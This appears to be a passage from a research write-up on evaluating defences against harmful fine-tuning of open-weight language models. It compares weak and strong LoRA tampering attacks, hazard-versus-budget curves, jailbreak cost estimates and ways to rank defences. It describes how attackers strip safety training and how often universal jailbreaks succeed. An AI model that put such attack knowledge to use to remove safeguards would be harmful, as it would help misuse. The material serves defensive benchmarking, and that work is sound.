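Hossain and colleagues compared two attack strengths on the same defences, because developers had designed several of those defences to resist weaker attackers. The weak attack was LoRA fine-tuning for at most 64 steps on data with 2% harmful examples. They searched 40 settings for the version that did the most damage to the undefended model, then tuned Booster and TAR-V (a version of TAR by the developers of T-Vaccine) against it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on each tuned model.

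Under the weak attack, tuning reduced Booster's hazard score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. The other reductions were smaller. Booster's score on Llama-3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and TAR-V's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the strong LoRA attack, hazard was at least 0.82 for both defences on all three models, whether tuned or not.

A leaderboard based on the weak attack would put tuned Booster well ahead on Qwen3-8B, while one based on the strong attack would show little difference between the defences. Booster seems to behave like defence A, but the ranking doesn't fully reverse because no defence did clearly better under the strong attack. The two attacks also differ in length and share of harmful data, so the results don't show which of these broke Booster. Testing a 64-step attack with purely harmful data and a long attack with 2% harmful data would separate the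 two effects.

The weak attack models a careless business better than it models an attacker, because an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to train on data that is 98% harmless. A ranking that uses the weak attack to separate failing defences should also show their results under the strong attack.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in a search system that ranks texts. Training the system on manipulated texts seemed to reduce attackers' success much more when the attackers could search for at most 128 steps than when they could run a wider search of up to 512.

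### Averaging over budgets

The mean hazard over an axis is the hazard to expect from an attacker whose budget is equally likely to fall anywhere on that axis, so averaging the whole curve still involves an assumption about budgets, just as picking a single budget does. In the example, 90% of budgets on the linear axis are above 1,000 steps, where A has already failed, compared with only a quarter on the logarithmic axis. TamperTest's integral makes the linear assumption, because it gives each of its 500 steps equal weight.

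The logarithmic average also depends on where the axis starts. If the evaluator starts at 100 steps instead of 1, the mean hazard is 0.70 for A and 0.65 for B, so B is ahead. Behaviour between 1 and 100 steps is a reason to choose a defence only if the evaluator has already decided that such short attacks matter.

It is better to state the assumption about attackers openly. If $p(b)$ is the share of attackers with budget $b$, the expected hazard is

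$$\bar H = \sum_b p(b)\, W(b).$$

Suppose some attackers stop at 100 steps and the rest continue to 10,000. A has the lower expected hazard unless more than 69% of attackers continue. Nobody has good data on that share, but a developer can at least judge whether it could plausibly exceed 69%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the area under their curves as average efficiency, defined as

$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{\bar C_{\max}} \int R \, d\bar C.$$

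As written, this is the average success rate over the range of compute, a number between 0 and 1. But the published values are in success per trillion operations, and are so small that they seem to have been divided by compute again. The measure is used to rank attacks that never reach the threshold. Against one version of the model Tulu 3, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50%, but PAIR's efficiency was seven times higher. After ten queries, PAIR had succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 31%, so most of the sevenfold gap reflects PAIR's lower compute per query. When attacks on two tampering defences both stay below the threshold, the hazard at the largest budget is a clearer tie-breaker.

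Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, built an area measure for fine-tuning itself, so it needs little adaptation. Their measure, relearning convergence delay, is

$$\text{RCD} = \int_0^\infty \left[E(t) - E_{\min}\right] dt,$$

where $E(t)$ is the unlearned model's error on the forgotten data after relearning for time $t$, and $E_{\min}$ is the error of a model fully trained on that data. In practice they add up the gap over a finite number of steps. A larger total means that the model takes longer to relearn.

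In terms of hazard, this is the area between the defended model's curve and the ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.88 and 10,000 steps, the area is about 530 for A and 2,100 for B. If the attack continued to 20,000 steps and both curves stayed flat, A's area would still be 530, but B's would be 3,900. B's area depends on when the evaluator stops, because its curve never reaches the ceiling. Tran and Woo avoid this problem by assuming that training always reaches the lowest error from any starting point, which excludes every defence with a lower ceiling.

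Tran and Woo also proved an upper limit on the measure for gradient descent, the simplest training method, on a convex loss, which has no misleading low points. The limit is the starting error gap multiplied by the condition number, which describes how unevenly the loss curves in different directions. A higher condition number makes training converge more slowly. Their unlearning method tries to increase both the gap and the condition number. A defence that only slows all training could therefore score highly, although an informed attacker may be able to restore the normal speed, as with SpecDef.

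### Pricing the search and comparing with the parent

None of these formulas includes the failed attempts before an attack works. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put a price on them for four closed models. They looked for universal jailbreaks, prompt attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cybercrime. Their imagined attacker draws random combinations of known techniques, tries each on 8 requests, and tests it on up to 103 only if at least half of the 8 succeed. The expected cost is

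$$\text{cost} = \bar c\,\left[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v} \times r.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $K_1$ is 8, $K$ is 103, and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first test. $|V|$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both tests, so the middle factor is the number of candidates an attacker expects to try. The factor $r$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful candidates are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea contain fewer real weaknesses than ten different ideas.

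This carries over to tampering quite well, because tampered weights, like a universal jailbreak, work for many requests once an attacker has them. If a fine-tuning run costs \$5 and one random setting in ten works, the attacker expects to spend \$50. If the attacker can recognise a hopeless run after a tenth of the training, the nine expected failures cost \$0.50 each and the total falls to \$9.50. The correction for near-copies would suit TamperBench, which includes three variants of jailbreak-tuning.

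The dollar figures depend heavily on such assumptions. Timm and colleagues recalculated them for 17 versions of the first test, and the median cost across fields ranged from \$120 to \$925 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and from \$285 to \$3,300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini was always 2.3 to 3.6 times as expensive to break as Grok. Ratios between models attacked in the same way seem much more stable than the costs, which is a good reason to report a defence's cost as a multiple of its parent's.

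Dividing by the parent's cost can change the order of defences only when they are built on different parents, since defences with the same parent are all divided by the same number. For the template attack on the Qwen2.5 models, reaching 50% success took 2.8 times as much compute on the model with 7 billion weights as on the one with 0.5 billion, though the success rate after ten queries barely differed, at 94% and 99%. Part of the extra compute comes from running a larger model, and comparing each defended model with its own parent removes that part.

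The multiple still depends on the threshold, but the logarithmic average gives a way round this. If two curves start at the same hazard and never fall, the area between them is the same whether one adds it up by budget or by threshold:

$$\int \left(W_{\text{parent}} - W_{\text{defended}}\right) d\log_{10} b \;=\; \int \log_{10} \frac{C_{\text{defended}}(h)}{C_{\text{parent}}(h)}\, dh.$$

For defence A the area is 1.23. Dividing by the range of hazard, 0.83, gives 1.48, so across all thresholds A typically multiplies the number of steps an attacker needs by about 30 ($10^{1.48}$). The same calculation gives B a factor of 8.5. But B's hazard never goes above 0.70, and the calculation treats every higher threshold as taking exactly 10,000 steps. B's factor is therefore only a lower bound, and comparing it with A's 30 is unfair to B.

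### Costs beyond the largest budget

Censored costs can only be partly ranked. A cost of more than 510 steps ranks above a cost of 126, but its order relative to a cost of 700 is unknown, as is its order relative to another censored cost, even one with a higher bound. A leaderboard should show defences as tied when their order is unknown. It can break the tie by comparing their hazard at the largest budget both faced, if it labels this as a different measure.

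Extrapolating the curve is tempting, and prompt attacks have a formula for it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled an attacker who keeps retrying the same harmful request. Some requests are easier to get through than others. If the chance of success per attempt follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. An evaluator who has measured the success rate $R_n$ after $n$ attempts can then estimate the number needed for a success rate of $\tau$, known as Budget@$\tau$:

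$$\hat N_\tau = n \left(\frac{1 - R_n}{1 - \tau}\right)^{1/\hat\alpha}.$$

A smaller $\hat\alpha$ means slower progress and a larger budget; the paper's explanation reverses this. In three tests with 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and it actually took 484, 320 and 223. These are good estimates, but the furthest extrapolation was to about 2.4 times the measured budget.

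Defence B's censored cost reveals little about its true cost. Fitting the same formula to B's last two points predicts that hazard reaches 0.75 after about 150,000 steps, while extending the straight line on the logarithmic axis predicts 100,000. If B's ceiling really is 0.70, the cost is infinite. Feng and colleagues add a version for this last case, in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable and the success rate levels off. But five points aren't enough to tell whether a curve is levelling off or climbing slowly. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which fits restarts with new random seeds better than the steps of one training run.

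A lower bound is safer than a prediction, and evaluators can calculate one for the number of runs in a search as well as for the length of each run. If none of $n$ random attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This "rule of three" holds because $n$ attempts with a success rate of $3/n$ would all fail only about 5% of the time. If 30 random settings all fail to break a defence, an attacker drawing from the same settings will probably need at least ten runs on average. The rule doesn't quite apply to TamperBench's 40 trials, because its search uses earlier results to choose later settings.

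Timm and colleagues use this rule when they find no universal jailbreak. They report a cost of more than \$14,200 for 12 of their 20 pairs of model and field, including all five fields for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They report the same bound for Grok 4.5 on biology, although Grok was the cheapest model to break in the other fields. These figures are identical because they reflect the size of the test, so they can't be used to rank the safeguards. They also apply only to random search. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones.

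Censored runs cause trouble within a single defence too, because an average over seeds needs a number for every run. Suppose five runs reach the threshold after 60, 80 and 90 steps, with two still short of it at 510. Counting the last two as 510 makes the average too low, and counting them as infinite makes it useless. The median, 90 steps, doesn't have this problem. Restarting unsuccessful runs, which would roughly halve the reported cost for GradDiff, avoids it as well. If $T$ is the step at which a run reaches the threshold, the expected cost with the best cut-off $t$ is

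$$C_{\text{restart}} = \min_t \frac{\text{E}[\min(T, t)]}{\Pr(T \le t)}.$$

With a cut-off of 90 steps, the average attempt takes 82 steps and 60% succeed, so the attacker expects to need about 137 steps (82 / 0.6). This estimate doesn't depend on how many steps the two failed runs would have needed.

### How certain the order is

The steeper the curve, the less an error in the hazard score changes the cost. At a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.05 would move A's cost from 290 steps to between 240 and 350. B's curve is flatter there, so the same error would move its cost from 32 steps to between 18 and 56. Beyond 1,000 steps, where B gains only 0.05 for every tenfold increase in budget, an error of 0.05 changes the cost by a factor of ten. An evaluator who can report only one number and needs a narrow margin should check the slope first, because the cost is precise where the curve is steep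 and the hazard score is precise where it is flat.

Ehghaghi and colleagues estimated uncertainty with ten random seeds and by resampling the test prompts 1,000 times. A tampering benchmark could do the same and recalculate the ranking for each resample, using the same resampled prompts for every defence so that easy prompts affect them all alike. The share of resamples in which defence A beats defence B is more useful than a separate margin of error for each. If A wins in 60% of resamples, the leaderboard should list them as tied.

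Training a defence is a source of chance, as are seeds and prompts. Running the same defence twice produces two different models, and most comparisons test only one. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises this issue for guarantees based on how much the weights reveal about the training data. Such a guarantee must specify whether it holds for every model that the training might produce, for the average one, or with some stated probability. A ranking of defences, rather than of particular released models, must specify the same thing and requires several trained copies of each defence.

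When defences differ only slightly, broad bands may be better than ranks. Timm and colleagues label a cost below \$500 as weak, from \$500 to \$5,000 as moderate, and above \$5,000 as strong. A defence close to a boundary can still change band by chance, but bands don't imply that evaluators can distinguish the fourth-best defence from the fifth.

### Choosing between delay and a lower ceiling

A developer choosing between A and B has to estimate the attackers' budget. If it is likely to stay below 460 steps, A is better. This could happen if the main concern is accidental damage from short fine-tuning runs, or if a similar model with weaker safeguards is available and most attackers would switch to it. If one persistent attacker is likely to publish the tampered weights, only the largest budget matters, and B is better even if nearly everyone else would stop early.

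The developer also has to decide whether a hazard score of 0.70 is much safer than 0.88, which depends on how the scores are distributed across prompts. A model could score 0.70 on StrongREJECT by answering 70% of the prompts perfectly and refusing the rest. Attackers whose requests are among the 70% would then get full answers, and the others could try rewording theirs. A model could also score 0.70 by answering every prompt with some details missing, which might hinder a novice more than an expert. Publishing the distribution would distinguish these cases.

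For hazards that require many correct steps, the lower ceiling could matter more than it seems. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 88% of the time, independently, the whole plan is right 28% of the time, compared with 3% at 70% per step. Real errors are not independent, and an attacker can check some steps in other ways, so the true advantage is probably smaller. For a phishing email, where one decent answer is enough, the difference between 0.70 and 0.88 hardly matters, and A's delay may be the only protection from either defence.
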